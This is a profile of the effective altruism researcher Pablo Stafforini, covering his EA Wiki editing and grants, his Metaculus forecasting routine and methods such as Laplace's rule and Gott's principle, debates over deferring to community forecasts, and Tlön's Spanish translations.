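# Pablo Stafforini on forecasting, longtermism and effective altruism research

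## Who Pablo Stafforini is and what his public record contains

Pablo Stafforini is an Argentine researcher, trained in philosophy, who has taken part in effective altruism since the movement began. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time. For example, a donor with $5,000 might compare what several charities would achieve with it before choosing one. Most of Stafforini's contributions are things readers use without noticing who made them, including an online encyclopedia, a newsletter, translations, and background research for a well-known book. He has also made public forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcome is known.

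Newcomers who look up a term on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site, may well find an article that Stafforini wrote or edited, and those who read only Spanish may encounter the same ideas in a translation his organisation produced. This gives him some influence over how the field describes itself, so his own views are worth knowing. They are hard to identify because other people wrote so much of the text that carries his name.

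Much of his work concerns longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist might prioritize guarding against engineered pandemics over fighting a present-day disease, partly because a bad enough pandemic could prevent all later generations from existing. Stafforini once worked for the philosopher William MacAskill, who ran a foundation from 2018 to 2024 that took a special interest in the stronger idea that the value of what people do today depends mainly on how it affects the very long-run future.

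An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The clearest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count, even if billions of people survived. Cause prioritization means comparing problem areas to decide where effort does the most good. For example, a foundation might compare spending its next million dollars on malaria with spending it on AI safety. Choosing between malaria charities is a narrower question, because the foundation has already settled on a problem area.

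An earlier version of Stafforini's home page quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", with technology changing the world faster than ever. Parfit added that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and may spread through the galaxy. Stafforini co-hosts a Spanish-language podcast named *La bisagra de la historia*, which means "the hinge of history".

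### Working life

Stafforini's own accounts give few dates, but the order of events is clear enough. As a student at Oxford, around 2010 or earlier, he met MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher who helped start effective altruism. He later spent several years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded. On his *About* page, Stafforini writes that as MacAskill's research assistant he did much of the background research for *Doing Good Better*, the 2015 book that presented effective altruism to a general audience.

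Some of his comments from that period are still on the EA Forum, under a second, older account named Pablo_Stafforini2. In one, he told another user that MacAskill was writing a book and thinking hard about how to make the ideas appeal to more people without giving up precision. In another, he supplied a passage from the philosopher Peter Singer's reply to a critic, with the volume and page number, a habit also seen in his later work.

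By 2020 he was planning an encyclopedia of effective altruism, which became the EA Wiki. He had also been active on Metaculus for about a year and a half by then, and he is a member of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records. From March 2022 to March 2023 he and Matthew van der Merwe wrote *Future Matters*, a newsletter on longtermism and existential risk. After that, he appears in the public record mainly as executive director of Tlön, a small nonprofit that translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk.

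He has since left that post. By May 2026 he was in charge of automating workflows at Epoch AI, and in October 2026 he gave his title on the EA Forum as "AI Enablement Manager". Epoch AI studies how AI is developing and, according to its recruitment page, *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, seeks researchers to improve public understanding of what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading. By his own description, Stafforini's job concerns how the organisation runs, so Epoch's published findings don't indicate his opinions. Copies of his Forum profile from as late as June 2026 still list him as the director of Tlön, and many readers will see that outdated description.

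### Recent writing

His latest listed Forum post dates from March 2025. In *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net*, Stafforini and two co-authors launched a Spanish-language library of effective altruism texts.

Stafforini's longest recent piece in his own voice is an entry on Situational Awareness LP, published in February 2026 in *Notes*, the wiki-like part of his website. Situational Awareness is a hedge fund that bets on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Few outsiders can invest in it, since the minimum investment is $25 million and the money is locked up for two years. Stafforini examines an alternative that relies on US rules requiring large investment managers to disclose many of their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A "copycat" can buy the disclosed portfolio on the day of the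 filing and hold it until the next disclosure.

He then tests how the strategy would have performed, spending most of his effort on what the filings leave out. They omit bets against a share and any securities listed abroad. For options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price, they list the share and a dollar value but not the set price, the expiry date or the cost of the contract. So he runs the test in two ways. One treats each option as a direct position in the share, and the other uses the market price of a representative contract.

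For example, suppose a portfolio has a disclosed value of $200 million, but only $152.5 million was spent on it because part of it is options that cost far less than the shares behind them. A profit of $22.5 million is a 14.75% return on the money spent. Dividing by the disclosed value would give 11.25%, which wrongly treats the difference as idle cash.

The entry shows more about how he works than what he believes. He writes that someone "sufficiently bullish" on the fund may find the strategy's loss of accuracy acceptable. He clearly takes the AGI thesis seriously enough to spend many hours on it, but he gives no probability or date for AGI in the entry.

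### What he wrote, and what he passed on

Stafforini's public record includes arguments, reports, shared links and editorial work. He argues when he gives reasons for a claim in his own name, and reports when he summarises what other people have said, as an encyclopedia article does. He shares when he posts a link to someone else's work, and edits when he corrects, arranges or commissions text that others wrote or translated. Only arguing commits him to a claim, but the other activities show what he thought worth the effort.

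His main Forum account, under the name Pablo, listed 46 posts in March 2026. Judging by the titles, hardly any of them are essays in which Stafforini sets out and defends a position alone. He wrote twelve with other people: nine issues of *Future Matters*, a set of flashcards with numbers that EA readers should know, and two announcements. He posted the other 34 alone. Of these, 21 have titles that refer to another person's or institution's work, such as Andreas Mogensen's paper "Maximal Cluelessness", Nick Bostrom's "Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy" or the final report of the Future of Humanity Institute. The remaining 13 are mostly news items, reading lists and questions to other users, including one from January 2022 about how many lives the US government's AIDS relief programme had saved.

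A linkpost is a forum post that shares someone else's text, often with an excerpt or a short comment. Stafforini's linkposts are not necessarily endorsements. In June 2022 he shared Michael Nielsen's "Notes on effective altruism", a long and partly critical essay by an outsider, and in November 2023 he shared Scott Alexander's "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism". Both were obviously worth an EA reader's time, but one probably can't infer more than that from the links alone. The pattern across many linkposts is better evidence. He repeatedly shared academic philosophy about future generations, so he clearly cares about the subject, whichever side he takes.

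The scores on these posts can mislead in the same way. Forum users vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a user's karma. Pablo had 11,190 karma in March 2026. His three highest-scoring posts were the Future of Humanity Institute report, the Nielsen essay and the Alexander essay, and readers may have voted for them to thank him for the link or to applaud the original author. The scores of all 46 posts add up to only about 2,750, a quarter of his karma, so most of it must come from the less visible parts of his record.

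In June 2026, Pablo's EA Forum profile showed 1,240 comments and 4,133 "topic contributions", the Forum's count of work on its topic pages, which are also the articles of the EA Wiki. That is about 90 topic contributions for every post, though the count gives a corrected comma the same weight as a new article. An encyclopedia article is supposed to report a debate fairly, even if he wrote all of it. His judgement affects what he included and how much room he gave it, but a reader looking for his opinion in the text will often find only a good summary of other people's.

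Stafforini and his co-author both put their names to *Future Matters*, so it is fair to say that he accepted its judgements of papers. As with other co-written work, it is usually impossible to tell who first thought of a judgement or how strongly each of them held it.

Stafforini's contribution is easier to separate from other people's in interviews. In *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization* (2014), he interviewed Christiano, then a computer science graduate student at Berkeley who also wrote about the far future. The answers are Christiano's, though the questions show what Stafforini wanted to know. The interview appeared on the EA Forum but is missing from the list of 46 posts, so that list understates his early work.

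Translations are the weakest evidence of his opinions. In the 2025 announcement, he and his co-authors wrote that the Spanish site offers many of the "most important or influential" articles by members of the movement, and an article can be important or influential even if its translators think it is mistaken.

Readers should also check where a sentence on Stafforini's own website came from before attributing it to him. Besides his notes, the site has a diary of quotations and a section called "Works", with a page for each publication he cites. Some of those pages have a summary that neither he nor the publication's author wrote. The one for Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* (2020), for instance, is labeled "AI-generated abstract". Stafforini also explains that his software can insert passages from other notes or from published works into a note, where they look "indistinguishable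 from text written directly in the file". He adds that most such passages are quotations.

Stafforini most often speaks for himself in his Forum comments. They are short replies to particular people, and the surrounding argument can be hard to reconstruct. In recent comments he complained that critics of the AI company Anthropic "often fail to grapple with the complexity of the situation", and added that he opposes mass surveillance whether or not its targets are American. He describes himself as no longer active on the Forum, but his profile showed these comments in October 2026 and had not shown them in June.

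In another recent comment, Stafforini considered whether a person involved in a financial fraud was likely to do such a thing again. In general, he reasoned, a past violation is evidence of a disposition to commit more, but getting caught can also change a person, and he was unsure which effect is usually stronger. In this case, he judged a repeat "very, very unlikely" based on what he knew of her background, the court transcripts and her present incentives.

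In the comments, Stafforini also comes close to defending his own line of work. Discussing a planned list of frequently asked questions, he argued that the answers should summarise the sources as well as cite them. He estimated that the FAQs he knew would lose at least half their value if only the references were left, mostly because the synthesis would be gone and partly because readers would have to open every link and hunt for the passage. Another user replied that summaries might lose important nuance on this particular topic. Stafforini immediately gave way, writing that he did not know the topic and had been judging only "on priors", that is, from what is usually true of such cases.

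## How he makes forecasts, and how well it has worked

Stafforini became interested in forecasting after reading *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock's book about people who predict world events unusually well. In 2020 he described his method in an interview with Jungwon for Ought, an organisation developing a forecasting tool called Elicit. He said he forecast because he enjoyed it, as other people enjoy video games or stamp collecting. He also thought the world would be much better if people predicted the future as rigorously as they explain the past. In his view, most people talk about the future to signal their hopes.

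Most of his public forecasts were on Metaculus, which three scientists founded in 2015. Some of the site's questions have yes/no answers. For others, about dates or quantities, users spread their probability over a range. Metaculus combines the answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Users can revise a forecast until the question closes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands, so an outdated one keeps lowering the user's score until they replace it.

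### The routine in 2020

Stafforini used to spend two or three hours a day on whichever questions the site showed him, and he often found that events had made a forgotten forecast out of date. The system he showed Jungwon was only a month or two old.

He received an automatic email for each new question. He opened the question, switched to Emacs, a programmable text editor, and pressed a shortcut that created a task with a link and a deadline. A small script read the closing date from the web page and scheduled the task to come back a fixed number of times before then. If that number were ten, a question closing in 100 days would return every ten days, and one closing in ten years would return about once a year. He called this "relatively crude", which is fair because news doesn't arrive at even intervals.

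Around 9pm, he worked through the day's list. He then read the latest comments on Metaculus, checked any question due to close within 24 hours and added the new questions. He compared this routine to blitz chess. On the day he used as an example, it took 52 minutes for about ten questions.

He valued the dated notes more than any other feature, because he tended to forget why he had chosen a probability. For a question about how many episodes a politics podcast would release before the 2020 US election, he wrote himself a list of steps to repeat at each update. When a question resolved, he reread his notes. If his forecast had differed from the community's and the community turned out to be right, he might trust that kind of reasoning slightly less in future. He had no systematic way of reviewing his record, though, and hadn't noticed any patterns.

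He built the system mainly to save time, and didn't expect to become much more accurate within a month or two. He recorded spending 43 hours learning Emacs. If the system saved him one or two hours a day, it would have made up for that time in three to six weeks.

The interview describes his practice in 2020. By May 2026 Stafforini described himself as no longer active on Metaculus, and he seems to have published no later account of his forecasting routine. His interest in automation lasted longer, and *My Emacs config* documents a personal setup that has grown to more than 7,500 lines of code. Metaculus now provides some of the features he had to build for himself. By default, it sends a reminder and then withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user reaffirms it.

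### Four steps to a forecast

He first decided how much to defer to the community prediction rather than rely on his own estimate. He often deferred almost completely, because a few minutes of research rarely convinced him that he knew better than everyone else. He said he would have deferred less with more time. When unprocessed questions piled up, he used Elicit to copy the community's whole distribution.

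Whether this was sensible depends on how good the community prediction is. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus reports that the community scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, about what a forecaster would get by always giving 67% to the outcome that occurred.

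The community's forecasts were less accurate on AI questions than that average suggests. In March 2023, its score over the full life of all resolved questions was 0.126, but its score on AI questions was 0.237, barely better than answering 50% every time. Only about 50 AI questions had resolved by then, so the AI figure is rough. Still, the evidence up to 2023 suggests that deferring to the community is a good habit for most subjects but a doubtful one for AI.

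The second step was to choose a prior, the probability he would start from before looking at the details of the case. He thought a couple of minutes' work was most useful here, and he constantly relied on Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in s of n past trials, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next one at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Suppose a country has had no coup in the last ten years. Then s is 0, n is 10, and the chance of a coup next year is 1/12, or about 8%. The raw frequency would put the chance at zero, but ten years is too short a record to justify that.

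The rule can mislead in several ways. With no record, it gives 1/2, which is far too high for most things people ask about. The result depends on where the forecaster starts counting and in what unit. A hundred quiet years would lower the 1/12 to 1/102. Ten quiet years give a 48% chance of a coup in the next decade if they count as ten trials, but 1/3 if they count as one. The rule also treats all trials as alike. One question that was new at the time of the interview was when the first human head transplant would occur, and the number of years without one is a poor guide because surgery keeps changing.

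He also used what J. Richard Gott calls the Copernican principle. It assumes that we are not looking at a thing at any special moment in its life, so the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Something that has lasted T years therefore has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. A podcast that has run for four years has an 80% chance of surviving one more year, a 50% chance of another four and a 25% chance of another twelve.

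The two rules are closely related. Applying Laplace's rule year by year gives an 11/21, or 52%, chance that ten quiet years will be followed by ten more, while Gott's formula gives 50%.

Gott's principle fails when we know roughly how far through its life something is. It gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180. A subtler problem arises on forecasting sites, where people tend to write questions about a government or a company when it already looks shaky. The principle assumes that the moment of asking isn't special, but in these cases it often is.

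Both rules are better than having no idea, but they are only a starting point. Vasco Grilo's *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023) compared the site's forecasts on yes/no questions with simple starting points of this general kind and found that the forecasts were much better. That supports Stafforini's decision to consider the community's forecasts first.

In the third step, he looked for what other users had shared. Some posted models written in Python, which he could paste into a task and run without leaving Emacs. He didn't follow the news, so he mostly learned about new developments from Metaculus comments. The fourth step was a quick search, if the question suggested an obvious one. For elections, he looked for polls, usually on Wikipedia.

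His example was a question about how many seats the Greens would win in the 2020 election in the Australian Capital Territory. He said he had "no idea whatsoever about Australian politics". He learned from Wikipedia that the party had won 10.3% of the vote in 2016, and compared its popularity then and in 2020. He then spread his probability over one to five seats to show how unsure he was. The Greens won six. A single miss by one seat is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that a few minutes of reading can't rule out much.

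Sometimes he had several hunches that weren't quite consistent, such as 50% for one period and another figure for a longer period that overlapped it. He used Elicit to turn them into one consistent distribution, and considered this its most interesting use. Stafforini defended a similar idea in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong. A user had estimated the probability of an event at 41% by intuition, calculated 47.6% from three earlier answers, and decided to use the calculated figure. Stafforini objected that the order of the questions was accidental, so the last answer shouldn't be the only one to change. He thought the user should adjust all four until they were as intuitive as possible while still being consistent.

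### The argument over deference

A reader of the interview objected that deference can be reasonable for each forecaster and still bad for the group. The reader compared this to a stock market in which everybody buys index funds, which hold the whole market. If nobody studies individual companies, share prices stop carrying information about them.

Stafforini first replied that the problem corrects itself. People defer to the community only as far as they expect it to be more reliable than they are, so if too much copying makes it less reliable, they will copy less. This is a good reason to think the community prediction won't collapse. But it doesn't show that forecasters will do as much independent work as would be best for the group, because someone who researches a question does all the work and shares the benefit with everyone who reads the result.

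Copying can also slow the community forecast's response to news, which his reply doesn't mention. Suppose five people research a question and ten others copy the community's 60%. If news then leads all five researchers to move to 80%, a simple median of the fifteen forecasts stays at 60% until some of the copiers update. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight and withdrawing old ones.

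His second reply was that a forecasting site should sometimes make deference rational. In many areas of life, he argued, people do better by relying on society's collective wisdom than on their own opinion. Knowing when to do so is a skill, and a site can test it only if it lets people defer.

Finally, he argued that if there are reasons to discourage deference, the site should change its scoring rather than ask players to restrain themselves. He cited a Metaculus formula that takes the logarithm of the probability a player gave to the actual outcome and subtracts the logarithm of the community's probability for it, so anyone who copies the community scores zero.

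Suppose the community is at 60% and a player moves to 80%. With natural logarithms, the player gains 0.29 if the event happens and loses 0.69 if it doesn't. The player therefore gains on average only if the true chance is above about 71%. A player who believes the chance is 70% should answer 70%, for an expected gain of about 0.02. Answering 80% would give a small expected loss.

Stafforini suggested that Metaculus could publish two rankings, one with ordinary scores and one with the community's part subtracted. The first could be seen as measuring the quality of players' credences (what they believe after weighing other people's opinions), and the second the quality of their impressions (what they believe before doing so).

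For example, a player might have an impression of 90%, see the community at 60%, and settle on a credence of 70%. The subtraction gives this player no reason to submit 90%, because the community's part is the same whatever the player answers. The best answer under either ranking is still 70%. The second ranking would be useful for showing how much players add to the community, but it wouldn't isolate their impressions. To do that, the site has to collect forecasts before people can see what others think.

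Metaculus replaced its old points with new scores in November 2023 (*Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*). The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Each score has its own leaderboard, so the new system resembles Stafforini's proposal, though there is no sign that his comment prompted the change.

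A forecaster can still gain points under the Peer score by copying the median, because a median usually scores better than the forecasts behind it do on average. Suppose three other people have answered 20%, 60% and 80%, and a fourth copies the median of 60%. Metaculus averages the differences in log score and multiplies by 100, so the copier gets about +27 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score that Stafforini cited would give the copier zero in both cases.

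To limit copying, many tournament questions now open with the community prediction hidden. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which by default count only the forecast standing when the community prediction appears. These scores come closer to measuring impressions than the subtraction does.

### His record

At the time of the interview, Stafforini ranked 14th on the Metaculus leaderboard, which was based on the old points. These rewarded people for making many accurate forecasts as well as for beating others, so they suited a system for covering every question in a few minutes each, often by deferring to others. His rank is therefore good evidence that he was efficient and reasonably accurate, but weaker evidence that he knew things the community didn't.

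His tournament results are more impressive. As of September 2022, the track record published by Samotsvety, his forecasting group, listed him as first in the Road to Recovery tournament and the second Li Wenliang tournament. He came third in the first Li Wenliang tournament. Under the rules Metaculus used for older tournaments, a forecaster who always matched the community would have scored zero overall. If those rules applied here, he must have beaten the community to finish first.

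Samotsvety won its best-known victories with a team that did not include Stafforini. The group won the team competition at INFER, a forecasting platform formerly called CSET-Foretell, in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 its relative score was −2.43, against −1.04 for the second-best team (lower is better). The team consisted of Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, who were also the group's main founders, according to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*. Stafforini's membership in the group suggests that strong forecasters respected his work.

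It is hard to say how much of his success came from the method. The published results don't show whether he used the Emacs system in each tournament, and no one has compared his forecasts with and without it. Samotsvety's page lists Brier scores for twelve of its fifteen members alongside the median of other forecasters, but Stafforini's entry has only the three placings and a link to his profile.

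Stafforini looked into whether the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had beaten betting markets and found that it had in 2008 and 2016. He called this "not very informative" because it was only a couple of cases, and recommended comparing Brier scores across the state-level forecasts. By the same reasoning, three tournaments are limited evidence of his own skill, and comparing his Brier score with the community's over hundreds of questions would be more useful.

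He didn't always agree with the market. In another comment, he noted that a betting contract implied a 16% chance that Donald Trump would be president the following February. He wrote that this looked "insane" and that he had bet against it. Trump left office in January 2021, so the bet won, but it would have had an 84% chance of winning even if the market's estimate had been right.

Jungwon also wanted to know which parts of Stafforini's process a machine could take over. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that skilled people still forecast better than bots in May 2026. Teams of top human forecasters had outscored teams of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance. The best single model trailed the top humans by about 16 Peer points, and a straight-line projection suggested that simple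 bots would pass them around June 2027. A projection from another benchmark put the date of parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Stafforini's second step seems to work well for bots. Among prize-winning bot makers in autumn 2025, 40% of the top fifteen calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. His first step may work less well. A bot whose instructions Metaculus had tuned to match the community prediction averaged 2.76 points per question on live questions, compared with 4.71 for the untuned version.

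## How he built the EA Wiki and the translations

The EA Wiki, the EA Forum's encyclopedia, grew out of the tags that users put on posts to help others find everything about a topic. In early 2021 the Forum's staff began turning most of these tags into encyclopedia articles, an idea they took from LessWrong. According to the wiki's FAQ, clicking a tag brings up an article about the topic and a list of the posts with that tag.

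Not every topic suits both a tag and an encyclopedia article. In *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* (2021), Aaron Gertler of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the Forum, wrote that "EA London Update" was a handy tag but made no sense as an article. His other example was the economist Abhijit Banerjee, who could have an article but was too narrow a topic for a useful tag. Articles like Banerjee's were marked "wiki only", and readers could find them through the Forum's search.

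Several earlier EA encyclopedias had failed to grow, mostly because they lacked volunteers. Hundreds of people already visited the Forum every day, so the EA Wiki had potential readers and editors from the start. An article's reading list also grew whenever someone tagged a new post, with no extra work for the article's writer.

### The grants

Stafforini had worked on one of those earlier attempts, EA Concepts, as project manager and a main author. CEA published this collection of short articles but later neglected it because it took so much time to maintain.

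According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* grant report, Stafforini received $17,000 to spend six months writing preliminary content for a new encyclopedia. The fund's managers were sceptical because his application didn't explain who would maintain it. After questioning him about this, Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the fund, estimated a 35% chance that the project would be well maintained in the longer term. Vollmer thought that was high enough to justify a fairly cheap grant. He also thought Stafforini was unlikely to write one-sidedly about topics he felt strongly about.

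Stafforini started by creating about 150 "stubs", articles of one sentence each, so that other editors would have something to build on. The EA Wiki's article on existential security began this way on 28 December 2020, with a sentence defining it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". In May 2021 he added about a thousand characters on how Toby Ord, who proposed the idea, thinks humanity could reach that state.

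In spring 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that serve the whole movement, gave Stafforini $34,200 for another six months. About 55% was his salary, and he could spend the rest on assistants and contractors. Max Daniel, who handled the grant, was pleased with the 80,000 words Stafforini had written under the first grant, but less sure of him as a strategist. Daniel thought Stafforini might have done better to show readers a little content early and learn from their reactions, and would also have liked an analysis of why similar projects had failed.

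Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *September-December 2021*, list a third grant, of $31,300 for five months. That brought the total to $82,500.

### The editorial rules

The EA Wiki's *Style Guide*, which Stafforini dates to 17 April 2021 on his website, adapts Wikipedia's manual of style. Writers should open each article with a definition and keep to an encyclopedic tone, without slang or humour. (He let himself off the last rule. One of his sample sentences complains that the guide should stop trying to be funny.)

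On controversial subjects, writers should summarise each side's evidence and arguments fairly without picking a winner. They may report other people's value judgements but must not seem to endorse them. They shouldn't state a claim as fact if someone with reasonable standards of evidence would dispute it, but they should state any other factual claim directly rather than present it as somebody's opinion.

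This leaves the editor to decide whose standards are reasonable. For instance, a sample sentence illustrating currency symbols states flatly that donating $3,000 to $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation can prevent a young child's death. Most Forum users would probably accept that, but a reader from outside the movement might want to see the calculation.

Sources go in footnotes, with page numbers where possible. Links to other websites belong in the footnotes or the lists at the end, so every link in the main text leads to another wiki article. Contributors could cite a source as briefly as "Ord, Precipice" and leave the formatting to an assistant.

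### One article and its editors

The article *Ethics of existential risk* illustrates these rules. In *The Precipice*, Ord discusses five grounds for caring about existential risk: the future, the present, the past, humanity's virtues and our possible significance in the cosmos. Stafforini and Michael Aird, the wiki's other main editor, disagreed at first about whether the article should cover all five.

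Stafforini wanted to include only reasons that count from an EA perspective. He argued that effective altruism is about benefiting others, who live either around now or in the distant future, so any duty we owe to our ancestors would be left out. After a long exchange with Aird he gave way, because existential risk is so central to the movement that the full range of arguments would be of interest, even if only as sociology or history.

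Stafforini then substantially rewrote the EA Wiki's *Ethics of existential risk*, adding 3,875 characters and removing 1,176, according to its edit history. He replaced a bulleted list of Ord's five grounds with a discussion of each, and the article still has this structure. It opens with a definition, credits the five grounds to Ord, and quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The passage on duties to the past includes the phrase "on this view", the kind of attribution the style guide requires.

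Stafforini was less careful in the part about the future, where he wrote, without attributing the view to anyone, that humanity's long-term potential determines "the scale of what is lost" in an existential catastrophe. He supported this with an estimate that the universe could sustain about 10<sup>35</sup> biological humans or 10<sup>58</sup> digital minds. But calling their absence a loss assumes it can be bad for people never to exist, and the next part of the article mentions philosophers who think such people don't matter morally.

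The article's most argumentative paragraph predates his rewrite. Its point is that a moral view can favour reducing existential risk without making it a priority, since progress on other problems, such as the welfare of farmed animals, may be much easier. The EA Wiki's article on longtermism is also the work of several people. In its recent history, two other users made the big changes and Stafforini made small edits.

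### The debate at the launch

When Gertler announced the wiki in March 2021, an anonymous commenter asked why EA writers shouldn't simply improve Wikipedia. The commenter argued that Wikipedia had far more readers and volunteers, existed in many languages, and was a place where the movement's ideas would have to compete with opposing ones. Wikipedia accepts an article only if its subject is "notable", which broadly means that independent sources have covered it. The commenter saw this rule as mostly an advantage, because articles on obscure subjects were the most likely to become outdated.

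Stafforini replied that he had edited Wikipedia for 17 years and considered its notability rules a very poor guide for a specialist encyclopedia. "Patient philanthropy", the idea of saving money now to do more good later, would fail those rules even though EA readers might well look it up. He had also tried the commenter's plan, spending a few months adding EA content to Wikipedia before he started the encyclopedia, and the results disappointed him.

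Gertler added that Wikipedia restricts paid editing. Vipul Naik had once sponsored articles on EA topics there, until Wikipedia banned his top editor and its moderators shut the work down. The commenter conceded some of the point about notability but still thought there was easy work to do on Wikipedia, such as an article on longtermism. Stafforini agreed that this work was valuable, and said that improving Wikipedia's EA coverage full-time would be one of the most impactful things a competent and dedicated person could do. He and Darius Meissner were writing a guide for volunteers.

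The commenter's second objection was harder to answer. A previous employer's internal wiki had gone out of date amazingly fast, and keeping it useful took constant meetings and staff formally responsible for it. Gertler had guessed that volunteers could keep the EA Wiki going on 15 to 20 hours a month, which the commenter thought far too low. Gertler replied that an article on longtermism goes out of date more slowly than a page of office passwords, and that the estimate was a bare minimum. For the wiki to flourish, 500 articles might need three hours each per year, or 125 hours a month.

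Stafforini conceded that "the base rates aren't in our favor", since similar projects usually fail. But he had treated his first grant as a cheap experiment, and he had written more than he promised and enjoyed it more than he expected. He gave himself about a 65% chance of staying on the project full-time for at least five years or finding a suitable replacement. He thought the wiki would probably keep growing and attract volunteers if it had one full-time writer, and that the way to find out was to try it for a year or so.

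The commenter wasn't worried about Stafforini's motivation, since CEA could always hire someone else. The worry was that CEA would stop paying.

### Sempere's evaluation

Something like the proposed test came nine months later, when Nuño Sempere considered in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (December 2021) whether the fund should renew the grant and whether Stafforini should carry on. Stafforini and Daniel commissioned the evaluation and read it before publication, and Sempere and Stafforini are both listed as members of Samotsvety, so it was less independent than the title suggests. However, Sempere started out sceptical because he had found the tags useful but rarely used the articles.

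Sempere compared the money and hours spent on the wiki with the words, page views and reading time it produced. Sempere then looked at whether it had helped newcomers learn about effective altruism and organised knowledge for researchers, the two benefits the funders had hoped for.

In the year to October 2021, people viewed the wiki's pages about 65,000 times and spent 1,800 hours on them, or about 35 hours a week. Stafforini usually worked on the wiki for 35 hours a week, though this had recently fallen to 20. So he spent roughly as long on it as all its readers combined. Sempere thought this was a poor use of Stafforini's time, because he was probably more experienced than most of its readers.

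The reading time is uncertain. Sempere's other source, Google Analytics, showed 68,627 views lasting 77 seconds on average, or about 1,470 hours, but the evaluation gives 1,016. Both figures include people who only wanted the list of posts on a page, which makes the wiki look more popular than it was. In the wiki's favour, nearly half of that year fell before the launch, and Sempere noted that a minute with a good summary can save someone an hour of searching.

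The wiki contained about 115,000 words by September 2021. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, volunteers had added 18,000, and 32,000 came from EA Concepts. The first two grants cost 79 cents per word he published, or about 25 cents if one counts the 200,000 words he said he had in his notes. Sempere put the rate for experienced freelance writers at around 30 cents a word. Each page view cost 75 cents, compared with about 10 cents for Robert Miles's videos on AI safety.

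The EA Wiki did not attract as many new editors as hoped. CEA ran an "editing festival" with prizes in April 2021, and Sempere counted the wiki edits of the people who took part. Stafforini had made 2,142 and Aird 734. The next most active person had made 49, and everyone else combined had made about 250. Most of the editors were already experienced Forum users.

Sempere also complained that most of the wiki's articles were very short, and wanted more in-depth ones. The EA Wiki's *History of existential risk* was an extreme case. When Stafforini last edited it, in August 2022, it still had no text, only three suggested readings and links to two related articles.

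Sempere advised the funders that the wiki was probably worth the money, mainly because it might become more useful as the movement grew. He thought its value so far did not justify its cost. He also thought Stafforini could probably find something more ambitious to do, such as writing longer articles, starting new projects based on the wiki, or doing original research. These judgments are compatible, since a project can be worth funding at $34,200 without being the best use of a talented person's year.

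The evaluation is also relevant to Stafforini's 65% forecast. In March he had written that lack of motivation was unlikely to be a serious problem, but by December he was reporting some burnout. Sempere thought this might come from a feeling that people didn't appreciate the wiki.

### After the grants

The fund took up Sempere's suggestion. Under the third grant, Stafforini was to spend 80% of his time on the wiki and 20% looking for projects where he might do more good.

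He kept editing after the five months were over. He revised the style guide in July 2022 and was still making small changes to the EA Wiki's *Existential catastrophe* article in March 2023. By May 2023, though, the FAQ, since revised, described the process for proposing new articles as "mostly on hiatus". Stafforini had moved on to other work and seems to have had no full-time successor, so the outcome he had given a 65% chance apparently didn't happen.

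The tags have done better than the encyclopedia. The Forum's staff now approve a new topic if it fits at least three posts by different authors and comes with a couple of sentences of explanation. It doesn't need a full article. They also turn down most pages about individuals, so they would probably now reject Gertler's example of a "wiki only" article, the one on Banerjee. People still edit the pages. The EA Wiki's *Events on the EA Forum*, a list of past debates and question sessions, was last edited on 30 October 2026.

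### Tlön and the translations

Tlön, the translation organisation that Stafforini went on to direct, has translated hundreds of the wiki's articles into Spanish. It covers effective altruism, existential risk and global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good. An undated copy of its home page lists a core collection in Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Turkish. Tlön also keeps a database of existing EA translations in many languages and has published Spanish versions of an online introduction to longtermism and another to utilitarianism.

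Its largest documented project is altruismoeficaz.net, the Spanish library it officially launched in March 2025 with funding from the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The site had over 650,000 words of translations, more than five times the length of the EA Wiki in 2021. The translations included the *EA Handbook*, dozens of well-known posts and the wiki entries, most of which were brief.

The short entries that bothered Sempere may be more useful in translation. As on the Forum, each article's tags link to explanations of its main ideas. English speakers can find plenty of other introductions to "existential risk", but for some of these concepts the translated entry may be the only introduction in Spanish.

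Tlön uses AI for much of the work around the translations. Every page has an audio version, and an artificial voice reads most of them. The team tried five speech services and chose ElevenLabs, although it cost about ten times as much as Microsoft's, which mispronounced some Spanish words. They had used human narrators before but decided they weren't worth the extra cost and organisation. AI also describes images for listeners, puts mathematical formulas into words and writes summaries of thousands of cited works. At the launch, Stafforini and his co-authors did not say whether AI had helped translate the articles themselves.

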